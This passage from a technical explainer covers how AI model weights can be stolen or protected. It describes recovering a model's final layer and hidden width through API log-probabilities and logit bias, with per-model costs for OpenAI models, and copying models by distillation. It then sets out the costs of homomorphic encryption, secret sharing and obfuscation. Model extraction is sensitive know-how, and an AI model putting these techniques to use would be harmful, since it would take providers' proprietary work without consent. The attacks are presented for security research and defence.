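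A toy model with three tokens and h = 2 shows why this matters. Let its matrix compute z₁ = g₁, z₂ = g₂ and z₃ = g₁ + g₂. Three prompts might produce the scores (1, 2, 3), (2, 0, 2) and (4, 4, 8). The last of these is twice the first plus the second:

(4, 4, 8) = 2 · (1, 2, 3) + (2, 0, 2).

However many prompts the copyist sends, each new list of scores is a combination of the same two lists. All the lists therefore lie in a plane inside three-dimensional space, and the plane's dimension, 2, is the hidden width h. For a real model, the copyist collects more than h lists and counts the independent directions among them. Rounding errors add false directions, but these are much smaller than the true ones. On five of six openly available models, the count was within one of the correct width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

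The same lists reveal W itself, with one ambiguity. If G is any invertible h-by-h matrix, then

W · g = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g),

so the copyist cannot tell W from W · G. The difference has no effect on the scores as long as the rest of the model changes to match.

OpenAI's interface returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not the complete list of scores. It also let customers add a constant to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias that developers use to encourage or discourage particular words. Within one answer, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores, once the copyist corrects for the added constant. The copyist could therefore reconstruct the complete lists piece by piece. With OpenAI's permission, the team tried the attack on five of its models.

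| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The width helps a competitor estimate a model's total size, but the team saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the layer. The layer is also only a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, W would have 32,000 × 8,192 weights (about 262 million), or 0.4% of the total.

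By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI and Google had both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have been enough to stop the team, who could also work out the scores by watching which token came first as they varied the logit bias. This cost about ten times as much. All of their attacks needed the logit bias. The team saw no obvious way to extend the method to the layers before W, which are not linear.

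### Training on the answers

Distillation doesn't try to find the original's weights, and the copyist needs to know nothing about its architecture. Training only has to bring the copy's answers closer to the original's. If the original assigns probability pₖ to answer k and the copy assigns qₖ, a common measure of the mismatch is

loss = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ.

Suppose the original gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a fox, and the copy gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is about 0.89. Training adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the loss, which is lowest, at about 0.80, when the copy's probabilities match the original's. If the interface returned only the label "cat", the loss would be −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and training would push the copy towards complete certainty. The copy would then have to learn from other photographs that this kind of cat looks a little like a fox.

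A language model can be copied from the plain text of its replies, because every token serves as a label for the text before it. If the copy gives three successive tokens of the original's reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Most of the correction goes to the token to which the copy gave the lowest probability. A reply of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 such corrections for a single query, whereas a query to an image classifier provides one label. This is largely why a copyist can learn so much from each query to a chat assistant, even if the provider hides all the probabilities and the reasoning trace.

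Measured results vary widely. In 2025, Wang and colleagues made copies of text classifiers with similar accuracy to the originals, but the copies could still have made different mistakes.

In 2026, Biswas and colleagues copied two networks that classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used their privileged access to recover some of the weights, then trained the rest of each copy on the original's labels. The copies agreed with the originals on 56.4% and 58.3% of photographs. Ordinary distillation did worse on three measures of behaviour, so knowing some of the weights helped. Shafran and colleagues' results for the same photographs are not directly comparable, because they measured accuracy and used different networks.

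Agreement is harder to define for a chat assistant, because two good replies to the same question may not share a sentence. Researchers can instead compare scores on tests of coding or mathematics, which measure accuracy. Zhao and colleagues cite work that reproduced performance like that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with minimal resources. A test score alone doesn't show how much of the skill came from copying, since the copyist's model could already do something before it saw any of the answers. A better measure is the share of the gap that training on the answers closed:

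share closed = (copy's score − starting score) / (original's score − starting score).

If a model scored 40% before distillation and 60% after, and the original scores 80%, distillation closed half the gap. The share of the gap closed can differ greatly between subjects, because the copy learns mainly from the kinds of query the copyist sent. The gains Anthropic reported from its own experiments are also gains in skill at particular tasks and don't amount to a duplicate of Claude.

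None of these methods can recover the full weights of a large current model, partly because each answer carries so little information. As Biswas and colleagues note, an answer chosen from K possibilities carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 3.3 bits for a label from ten categories and 16.6 bits for a token from a vocabulary of 100,000. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each takes 8 trillion bits to store. If the weights contained no redundancy, a copyist would need at least 480 billion tokens to determine them, which would cost $12 million at the $25 per million tokens assumed earlier. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so each token carries less than the maximum, and at one bit per token the cost would be $200 million.

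A well-funded copyist could perhaps pay that, and the largest campaign that Anthropic reported may already have collected more than a trillion tokens. But the copyist has no way to calculate the weights from the text. The bends in a small ReLU network's output reveal its weights, but a copyist can't use them on a model that takes tokens as input. The linear algebra that recovers the last layer doesn't work on earlier layers.

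## Homomorphic encryption: running a model on encrypted numbers

A dishonest host can copy a model's weights straight from memory, while a customer can only infer the model's behaviour from its answers. Homomorphic encryption could prevent this copying, because a machine that computes on ciphertexts never holds the unencrypted numbers. The schemes in the 2020 Sandia report mostly handled single bits. Most work on running language models under homomorphic encryption now uses CKKS, named after its four inventors, which handles thousands of decimal numbers in one operation.

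### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

A toy scheme with one number per ciphertext is enough to explain the principle. The secret key is 37, and all arithmetic is modulo 10,000, which means that 10,000 counts as 0, 10,001 as 1 and so on. To encrypt a number m, the customer picks a random number a and a small random error e, and calculates

b = 37a + 100m + e (modulo 10,000).

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b).

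| Number | a | e | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 412 | 2 | 5,546 |
| 5 | 158 | −1 | 6,345 |

The server, which doesn't know the key, adds the two pairs and gets (570, 1,891). The customer decrypts this by subtracting 37 × 570 from 1,891. The result is −19,199, which equals 801 modulo 10,000, and dividing by 100 gives 8.01. Rounding removes the error and gives 8, so the server has added 3 and 5 without seeing either number.

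The server can also multiply an encrypted number by a weight it knows. If it multiplies both halves of the first ciphertext by 4, it gets (1,648, 2,184), which decrypts to 12.08. This also multiplies the error by 4.

Anyone could break the toy scheme by trying all 10,000 keys. In a typical CKKS set-up, a and b are polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, each of which can have more than 500 digits. Without the errors, an attacker could find the key by solving ordinary linear equations.

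Most weights are fractions, so the server has to write them as whole numbers. A weight of 0.25 becomes 25, and the product then carries two factors of 100 instead of one. Another such multiplication would push it past 10,000, where it would wrap round and lose its meaning. CKKS therefore starts with a far larger modulus and, after each multiplication, divides both the ciphertext and the modulus by the surplus factor. This step, called rescaling, uses up one level of the modulus, so a ciphertext with 13 levels left allows 13 multiplications in a row.

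Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work. If s is the key, the product of the two hidden numbers is

(b₁ − sa₁)(b₂ − sa₂) = b₁b₂ − s(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) + s²a₁a₂.

The result has three parts instead of two, and decrypting it requires s² as well as s. The server converts it back to an ordinary pair using an evaluation key, which is an encryption of s² that the customer supplies in advance. This conversion is called key switching.

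### Vectors, rotations and refreshing

A CKKS ciphertext of the size above has up to 32,768 slots, each holding one number, and one addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. A neural network also needs sums across slots, because each unit adds up many weighted inputs. The server gets these sums by rotating the vector, which shifts the contents of every slot by the same number of places.

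Suppose the encrypted input is (1, 0, 2, 1) and the weights are (2, 5, 1, 3). Slot-by-slot multiplication gives (2, 0, 2, 3). Rotating this by two places and adding it to the original gives (4, 3, 4, 3). Rotating that by one place and adding again gives (7, 7, 7, 7), and 7 is the weighted sum. Each rotation also rearranges the key, so the server needs another key switch to return to the original key. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports that key switching often takes the largest share of the computation in CKKS.

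When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the server refreshes it by bootstrapping. It first relabels the ciphertext as one with a much larger modulus. In the toy example, decryption gave −19,199, which became 801 only because 20,000 counted as zero. With a modulus of 100 million, it no longer does, and the sum of 3 and 5 would decrypt to −191.99. The server has to remove the unwanted multiple of 10,000 without seeing it, so it uses the ciphertext to evaluate a polynomial that approximates taking a remainder. This itself takes many multiplications. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses settings for language models in which a refresh consumes 15 levels and leaves 13 for the model.

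To make a query, the customer generates the keys, packs the input into a vector and encrypts it. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) lists four kinds of key: a public key for encryption, a secret key for decryption, evaluation keys for multiplication and further keys for rotation. The customer sends the server the encrypted input and every key except the secret key. The server runs the network by multiplying, adding, rotating, rescaling and refreshing ciphertexts, then returns an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt.

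### Where the time goes

Ciphertexts are far larger than the data they hide. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* that the internal values for 1,024 tokens take up about 2 megabytes unencrypted and 1.3 gigabytes encrypted. Even unencrypted weights grow, because the server has to write them as polynomials before multiplying them with ciphertexts. Llama-3-8B, an openly released Meta model with 8 billion weights, normally takes up about 16 gigabytes. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Cerium* that it grows to 112 terabytes in this form, partly because layouts that save rotations repeat each weight many times. Their software stores repeated values once, reducing the total to 982 gigabytes. That is still more than ten times the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100,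 a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models).

A standard method takes 252 rotations to multiply an encrypted vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix of weights. *Cachemir* reduces this to 52 by filling unused slots with copies of the vector.

GPUs are also poorly suited to this arithmetic. Their fastest circuits multiply low-precision numbers, which is enough for ordinary neural networks, but CKKS needs exact remainders of large whole numbers. In *FHECore*, Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues (2026) profiled four encrypted programs on an A100, an older GPU than the H100. The number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that speeds up polynomial multiplication, took 66% of the running time on average.

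Bootstrapping is by far the slowest single operation. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. Each bootstrap took 19.5 milliseconds on one H100, so at that speed all of them would take 115 seconds, almost a third of the total of 370 seconds.

Many of the refreshes are necessary because CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate. Language models also use softmax, which turns a list of scores zᵢ into positive shares that add up to 1:

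shareᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The server has to replace the exponential and the division with polynomials or repeated approximation. For example, it can approximate 1/x by starting with a guess y and repeatedly replacing it with y(2 − xy). If x is 4 and the first guess is 0.1, the next values are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each round uses two levels, so six rounds use 12 of the 13 levels, and a wide range of inputs requires more rounds.

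In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that one encrypted division took about 45 seconds on an ordinary processor. They reduced this to 4.8 seconds by converting the number to another encryption scheme, TFHE, which can look up any function in a table but handles numbers one at a time. This would make TFHE slow for the thousands of exponentials in a softmax, but each softmax needs only one division.

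The approximations need not make the answers worse. *Cachemir* reports that Llama-3-8B predicted a standard set of Wikipedia text as well with polynomials as with the original functions. However, a polynomial is accurate only within the range its designer chose, and a wider range requires more multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, keep the range narrow by mathematically rotating the weights, which spreads a few extreme values over many slots. They set the range from sample texts and add safety margins because some customers' inputs may still produce values outside the range found in the samples.

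### Measured times

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the fastest results for reading a prompt on a single H100. The system automatically divides work among several GPUs. The researchers tested it on Llama-3-8B and on BERT-Base, a much smaller model that classifies text instead of writing it.

| Task | System | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | TurboFHE | one H100 | 94.5 s |
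| Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | TurboFHE | eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | Fan and colleagues' system | one H100 | 366.4 s |
| Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | Cerium | one H100 | 370 s |
| BERT-Base, one input | TurboFHE | one A100 | 24.6 s |
| BERT-Base, one input | THOR (2025) | one A100 | 602 s |

The comparison with THOR is a fair test of the software, because You and colleagues ran THOR's published algorithm on the same type of GPU. Adding GPUs shortens the wait but uses them less efficiently. Eight H100s take 25.3 seconds, which is 202 GPU-seconds, more than twice as many as one H100 uses alone.

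Writing a reply takes much more computation per token than reading a prompt. The server can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which fills the slots of each ciphertext, but it has to write a reply one token at a time, with a separate pass through every layer for each token. *Cachemir* avoids some of this work by keeping encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens, which take up about 17 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens. It still needs 1.61 minutes per token with Llama-3-8B on an A100. In that time, TurboFHE processes more than half of a 128-token prompt on the same type of GPU.

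Even that figure may be too low. *ROSETTA*, a later paper that shares three authors with *Cachemir*, reimplemented the *Cachemir* system and reports 8.16 minutes per token for it on an A100, compared with 5.18 minutes for its own system. Both papers estimate the total by adding up the times of separate components rather than timing a complete reply.

In most of these designs, the customer also has to stay online while the server generates text. For each token, the customer decrypts the scores, picks one, encrypts it and sends it back. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, built a system in which the server picks the token without learning which one it is. The server has to process every entry in the vocabulary to do so, but this step took only about 2% of the running time. Running GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights,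 on an H100 took 4,630 seconds for the prompt and then 544 seconds per token. Their software needed 368 milliseconds per refresh, about 20 times as long as TurboFHE's, so a faster library would probably make the system much faster.

### What encryption adds to the bill

Without encryption, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token. For the 128-token prompt, that is

2 × 8 billion × 128 ≈ 2 trillion operations.

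Each second, an H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion of the low-precision operations that neural networks use, so the arithmetic takes about 2 milliseconds. The GPU must also read 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. It can do both at once, so the ideal time is about 5 milliseconds. TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds is about 20,000 times as long.

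Real software is slower than the ideal. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 30 milliseconds for the unencrypted prompt on an H100, which reduces the ratio to about 3,000. This slowdown applies to someone who rents a GPU and runs one short prompt at a time. The 20,000 figure is the better guide for a busy service, which groups many customers' requests to keep each GPU near its limits.

Grouping requests widens the gap further for replies. An A100 takes about 8 milliseconds to read the weights once, and an unencrypted server can use that reading to generate a token for each of 100 customers. Each token then takes about 0.08 milliseconds of GPU time, and *Cachemir*'s 97 seconds is more than a million times as long. Encrypted requests could share some work too, but Jayashankar and colleagues leave this to future research because of the memory that simultaneous requests would need.

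Suppose an H100 GPU rents for $3 an hour and a provider charges 10 cents per million tokens for a small model like Llama-3-8B.

| | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time for the 128-token prompt | 5 milliseconds | 94.5 seconds |
| Computing cost of the prompt | $0.000004 | $0.08 |
| Computing cost per million tokens read | $0.03 | $615 |

The encrypted computation costs about 6,000 times what the provider charges, and 25 times the $25 per million tokens assumed earlier for Claude, a far more capable model. Generating a reply costs even more per token. If an A100 costs $1.50 an hour, each token costs 4 cents at *Cachemir*'s speed, and a 500-token reply takes 13 hours and costs $20. At *ROSETTA*'s speed, the same reply takes 43 hours and costs $65.

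In the earlier example, a provider with a billion queries a year could afford to spend 2 cents more on each to prevent a $20 million loss. Processing one short prompt under encryption costs four times that, before the model generates any of its reply. The same $20 million would pay for about a million replies of 500 tokens, so only a provider with few and very valuable queries could consider homomorphic encryption.

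The largest models would cost far more to run. If running time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take over three hours and cost about $10 to read 128 tokens. Many large models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token, selected based on the text. A server processing encrypted text couldn't determine which weights to use, so it would probably have to use them all.

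### Whose secrets it keeps

All this overhead protects only the customer's data, because the server in each system above holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the server's weights. *ROSETTA* promises to keep both the weights and the customer's input private, but it hides the weights only from the customer, who would not receive them from an ordinary hosted model either.

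To hide the model from a cloud host, the provider must also encrypt the weights. Multiplying a weight by an input then means multiplying two ciphertexts, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes as requiring substantially more computation. Cerium's compression would also stop working, because it relies on repeated values, and ciphertexts look random.

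In one of Cerium's component tests, a B200, a newer GPU than the H100, multiplied two encrypted 128-by-128 matrices in 41 milliseconds. Llama-3-8B's weights would fill about 490,000 blocks of that size. As a rough estimate, multiplying by each block in turn would take five and a half hours, compared with 241 seconds for the whole prompt on the same GPU with unencrypted weights. A layout designed for encrypted weights would probably be faster.

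In the simplest arrangement, the provider keeps the only secret key, encrypts the weights once for the host, and encrypts each query and decrypts each answer. The host learns neither the weights nor the customer's data, but the provider still sees that data, as it would in an ordinary service.

Small errors in the decrypted answers can leak information about the key. In the toy example, the sum decrypted to 8.01, and the extra 0.01 depends on the key. A host that knew the ciphertext (570, 1,891) and the exact result of 801 could narrow the key down to ten possibilities. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack because their customer never returns a decrypted result to the server. If the provider holds the key, though, a customer could pass every answer to the host, and together they could recover the key and decrypt the weights. The provider can guard against this by rounding its answers or adding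 noise to them. Answers returned as plain text are already heavily rounded, so the risk is greater for services that return precise scores.

### How a host and a customer could steal encrypted weights

If the customer doesn't want the provider to see the query either, two keys are necessary. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) examines a protocol of this kind. The customer encrypts the query with one key, the provider encrypts the weights with another, and the host combines them into a result that neither key can decrypt alone. The customer and the provider each do part of the decryption, and only the customer puts the parts together and reads the answer.

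The protocol is safe as long as the host runs the agreed computation. A dishonest host can send back the encrypted weights instead of the answer. The contents are still encrypted under the customer's key, so the provider cannot tell the difference and does its part of the decryption as usual. The customer then reads the weights. The host and customer can repeat this until they have the whole model, while the provider sees only normal traffic. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. The provider could stop it by reading each result first, but would then learn the customer's answer.

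Their solution is to hide test inputs among the customer's data. The provider reserves some slots of the ciphertext for secret inputs whose correct outputs it can calculate itself, and shuffles the slots so that the host can't tell which ones hold the tests. When the result comes back, the provider multiplies every slot by a random number and lets the customer decrypt only this disguised version. The customer returns a hash, a short fingerprint, of the values in the test slots. If it matches the provider's calculation, the provider reveals the random numbers so that the customer can recover the answer.

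If d slots hold the customer's data, m slots hold tests and the host replaces k slots with stolen weights, the chance that it avoids every test is at most

(d / (d + m))^k.

If 32 of the 1,024 slots are tests, a host that takes 10 weights at once escapes detection up to 73% of the time. The chance falls to at most 1.7% for 128 weights and to less than one in 10 million for 512.

A patient thief would take one weight per query. With two test slots, each theft succeeds with a probability of 1,022/1,024, so the thief would get about 500 weights on average before failing a test. The chance of taking all 32,768 weights of the small model in Sperling and Kulkarni's example is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸. This assumes that the provider stops serving both parties after the first failure. The example is also simple enough to need no bootstrapping, so it is a poor guide to how much computation a language model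 would need.

### How far the cost could fall

The best argument for homomorphic encryption is its recent progress. Running BERT-Base on encrypted data became 24 times faster on the same type of GPU between THOR's publication in 2025 and November 2026. One more gain of that size would let an H100 process the Llama prompt in about 4 seconds. Nearly three gains of that size would bring the computing cost down to the assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens.

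When You and colleagues ran Cerium's algorithm on a single H100, one layer of Llama-3-8B took 10.6 seconds, the same as with Cerium's own software. At that rate, all 32 layers would take 340 seconds. TurboFHE cut this to 94.5 seconds by using a different algorithm, Sylph. This suggests that the software already uses the GPU well, and that further large gains depend on better algorithms or different chips.

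Special chips look promising. Daksha and colleagues propose adding a circuit for this arithmetic to ordinary GPUs. In simulation, it made complete encrypted programs 2.12 times faster and enlarged the chip by 2.4%. Intel demonstrated a dedicated chip, Heracles, in early 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it performs encrypted operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon, an Intel server processor. However, in *ROSETTA*'s tests with Llama-3-8B, an A100 GPU was also about 26 times as fast as a Xeon. If Heracles's gains on single operations carried over to a whole model, it would be roughly 40 to 200 times as fast as the A100.

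A 200-fold gain would reduce the cost of reading a million tokens from $615 to about $3, if the chip cost no more to rent than an H100. Some customers with sensitive data might pay that, although replies would still cost about $200 per million tokens. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* (2026) describes Heracles as a proof of concept, not yet a useful product. Jayashankar and colleagues also point out that existing special chips can't run a program that exceeds their memory, which is a problem for large models. Even so, a commercial market may be forming. SiliconANGLE's *Niobium brings fully encrypted AI workloads to the cloud with The Fog* reports that in April 2026 the start-up Niobium announced a cloud platform for encrypted computing, which it planned to open later that year.

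Small models are already affordable to run on encrypted data. ResNet-20, a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, takes 0.62 seconds per encrypted image on an H100, compared with 3 milliseconds unencrypted. Its accuracy is 91.4% either way. At $3 an hour for the H100, an encrypted answer costs about 0.05 cents, the same as Google's minimum price for a prediction in 2016. Jayashankar and colleagues also suggest uses for which a slower model is fast enough, such as estimating a patient's genetic risks or helping a law firm find relevant documents in a client's files. These figures are for unencrypted weights, so hiding a classifier from its host would cost more, though perhaps not prohibitively. Encryption also does not prevent customers from copying a model through its answers, and small classifiers are the cheapest to copy this way.

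## Splitting or scrambling the computation, and what encryption cannot hide

Multi-party computation hides the weights by splitting each one into random-looking numbers instead of encrypting it. The model's owner gives these numbers to separate machines, which compute on them with ordinary whole-number arithmetic. This takes much less computation than homomorphic encryption, but the machines have to exchange a lot of data, and the weights stay hidden only if the machines' operators don't pool their numbers.

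### Arithmetic on shares

Suppose a model has a weight of 7, a customer's input is 5, and two servers do all arithmetic modulo 100. The model's owner picks a random number, 62, for server A and gives server B 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The customer splits 5 into two shares, 81 and 24, in the same way. A server that sees only one share of a secret number learns nothing about that number.

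To add the secrets, each server adds its own shares. A gets 43 and B gets 69, which sum to 112, or 12 modulo 100. Multiplying a secret by a number that both servers know is just as easy. If each server triples its share of the weight, A has 86 and B has 35, which sum to 121, or 21. The servers don't need to exchange messages for either step.

They do need to communicate to multiply two secrets, because the product includes terms such as 62 × 24, whose factors are on different servers. The usual solution is a multiplication triple. Before the query arrives, a dealer picks two random numbers a and b, calculates c = ab, and splits all three into shares.

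| | Secret value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Input x | 5 | 81 | 24 |
| a | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| b | 12 | 50 | 62 |
| c = ab | 60 | 85 | 75 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. A gets 51 and 31, B gets 26 and 62, and they send each other these results. Both now know that w − a = 77 and x − b = 93. These numbers don't reveal w or x, because the servers don't know a or b. If α stands for w − a and β for x − b, then

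wx = c + αb + βa + αβ.

Each server computes the first three terms from its own shares, and A also adds αβ. A gets 19 and B gets 16, which add up to 35, the product of 7 and 5.

The servers can use each triple only once. If they used the same a for two weights, the difference between the two values of α would equal the difference between the weights.

### Why comparisons are slow

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying weight matrices by vectors. The servers can treat a whole matrix as they treated w, using a random matrix in place of a, so they need only one exchange of messages for all the products in a matrix multiplication.

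A rectified linear unit takes more work, because its output depends on whether a sum is negative. Suppose the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers. A server with a share of 62 can't determine the sign from that share alone. If the other share is 45, the sum is 7, but if it is 20, the sum is 82, which stands for −18. The servers must compute the sign from the binary digits of their shares. Each carry depends on the digits before it, so this takes several exchanges.

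Softmax takes even more. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, have the servers find the largest score through repeated comparisons and subtract it from all the others. The remaining exponentials are then all of negative numbers, and the servers approximate e^x by

(1 + x/32)^32,

which they calculate by squaring five times. If x is −2, the values are 0.9375, 0.879, 0.772, 0.597, 0.356 and 0.127, compared with an exact answer of 0.135. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the servers must exchange messages at least five times before they can start on the division.

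Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, estimate the total time on a given network as

time = computation + 2 × data sent / bandwidth + rounds × delay.

A 128-token input to BERT-Base is projected to take 3.36 seconds when the delay between servers is half a millisecond, and 9.94 seconds when the delay is 4 milliseconds and bandwidth is lower. Both figures imply about 1,100 rounds of messages. If one server were in Europe and the other in the United States, with a delay of 80 milliseconds, the rounds alone would take about a minute and a half. The servers therefore need to be close together, even though they should belong to different companies.

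### Measured times and data

In 2023, *PUMA* became the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights under multi-party computation. It splits each number into three shares and gives each of three servers a different pair of them, so any two servers can reconstruct the number but one alone cannot. With an 8-token prompt, LLaMA-7B took 200 seconds to produce its first token and another 164 seconds to produce the second. Both tokens matched those the model produces without encryption.

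*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 encrypted systems, some of which use homomorphic encryption. The table combines its figures for three systems with Ma and colleagues' result. SIGMA's ranges cover models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and the other rows are for models of about 7 billion.

| System | Who computes | Time per token | Data sent per token | One-time keys per token |
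|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | three servers | 164 s | 2.1 GB | – |
| SIGMA (2024) | two servers and a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | 255–419 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | customer and provider | 832 s | 5.6 GB | – |
| FuseFSS (2026) | two servers and a dealer | 5.6 s (16-token prompt) | not given | 69 GB |

SIGMA and FuseFSS use function secret sharing, in which the dealer prepares keys that let the servers compare values with fewer messages. This saves time during the query, but the keys are very large, and the table does not include the time needed to make and deliver them.

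Most of FuseFSS's apparent lead over SIGMA came from differences in test conditions. When Ma and colleagues ran both systems on the same new GPUs with the same 16-token prompt, SIGMA took 6.1 seconds and FuseFSS was only 8% faster. Das and colleagues found this kind of problem throughout the field. Of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems they covered, only one had published results that they considered directly comparable.

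Sending the data probably costs more than the computation. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for a GPU, FuseFSS's two GPUs would cost about 1 cent for the 16-token prompt. If a cloud company charged 5 cents per gigabyte leaving its network, delivering the 69 gigabytes of keys would cost $3.45. Delivery would also take about a minute at 9.4 gigabits per second, ten times as long as the computation, and the next token would require a new set of keys.

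Larger models make this worse. Das and colleagues project that SIGMA would need about 115 seconds, 58 gigabytes of messages and 1.4 terabytes of keys per token for a model with 70 billion weights. At that size, they estimate that the systems they projected would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as an unencrypted model. In their survey, the largest model that used all its weights for every token and ran with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024.

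Changing the model's design can reduce the computation and data transfer that cryptographic protection requires. Some large models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *SecMoE* (2026) reports a protocol for such models that sends between 1.8 and 29.8 times less data than two earlier systems, but the amount still grows almost in proportion to the number of experts. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing for a 12-layer model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Processing 2,048 tokens took 77.3 minutes on one A100 GPU.

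### Companies that must not cooperate

Two servers that hold all the shares between them can add them up and get the weights. They would only have to do this once, and neither the provider nor its customers would see any change in the service. An intruder who broke into both servers could do the same. The dealer could also get the weights with help from just one server. In the example, a dealer who knows that a is 30 and learns from either server that w − a is 77 can calculate that w is 7. The provider therefore needs two or three independent companies and has to rely on contracts and reputation to keep them from colluding.

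Such partners may be hard to find. The second company has to supply GPUs for a model it can't see, close enough to the first company's data centre to keep the delay short, and it will want payment. Spreading the shares over more companies makes collusion harder but slows the computation. In tests on very small neural networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that going from two parties to five increased the time from under a second to several seconds, not counting network delay. Most protocols also assume that every party follows the rules. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, only four protect against a party that breaks the rules.

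The customer can take the place of the second company, as in BumbleBee, since a customer has no reason to help the provider read their own query. But exchanging the 5.6 gigabytes needed for each token would alone take seven and a half minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The provider's machine also holds the weights unencrypted, as in most of the homomorphic systems, so a dishonest host can still copy them.

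*PUMA* lets an owner protect its weights from the hosts by distributing shares of them among the three servers. FuseFSS can also work with secret weights, but Ma and colleagues treat the model as public by default.

### Programs that run but cannot be read

Program obfuscation would remove the need for partners. The owner would convert the model into a scrambled program and give it to the customer, who could run it on any computer but not work out the weights. This would suit on-premises customers, for whom the other cryptographic methods work badly.

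In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, gave a precise definition of the strongest version, called virtual black-box obfuscation. Let C be the original program, O(C) the obfuscated one and A any efficient attacker who has the code of O(C) and tries to answer a yes-or-no question about C. The definition requires that some efficient attacker S, who can only send inputs to C and read its outputs, does almost equally well:

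| Pr[A(O(C)) = yes] − Pr[S with queries to C = yes] | ≤ ε,

where ε becomes negligible as the program grows. In other words, having the code is no more useful than having an account with a hosted version.

They then proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. Their proof relies on the fact that anyone who has a program's code can use it as an input. The example is a program with a secret password, a secret reply and two modes. In the first mode, the program returns the reply if the input is the password and 0 otherwise. In the second, it takes another program as input, runs that program on the password, and returns 1 if the result is the secret reply.

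Someone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed the first mode to the second and get a 1. If the first mode always returned 0, they would get a 0. To tell these two cases apart, a customer who can only send queries would have to guess the password or the reply, which is practically impossible if both are long.

The example is contrived, as Barak and colleagues concede, and it doesn't show that a useful language model can't be obfuscated. However, they extended the result to programs that are only approximately correct after obfuscation. Under standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, it also holds for circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, much like a unit in a neural network. Under those assumptions, therefore, no obfuscator can work for every shallow network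 either.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated program came from. The two toy models from the beginning, 3 · max(0, 2x) and 1 · max(0, 6x), are such a pair, so someone with the obfuscated program could not tell whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 6 and 1.

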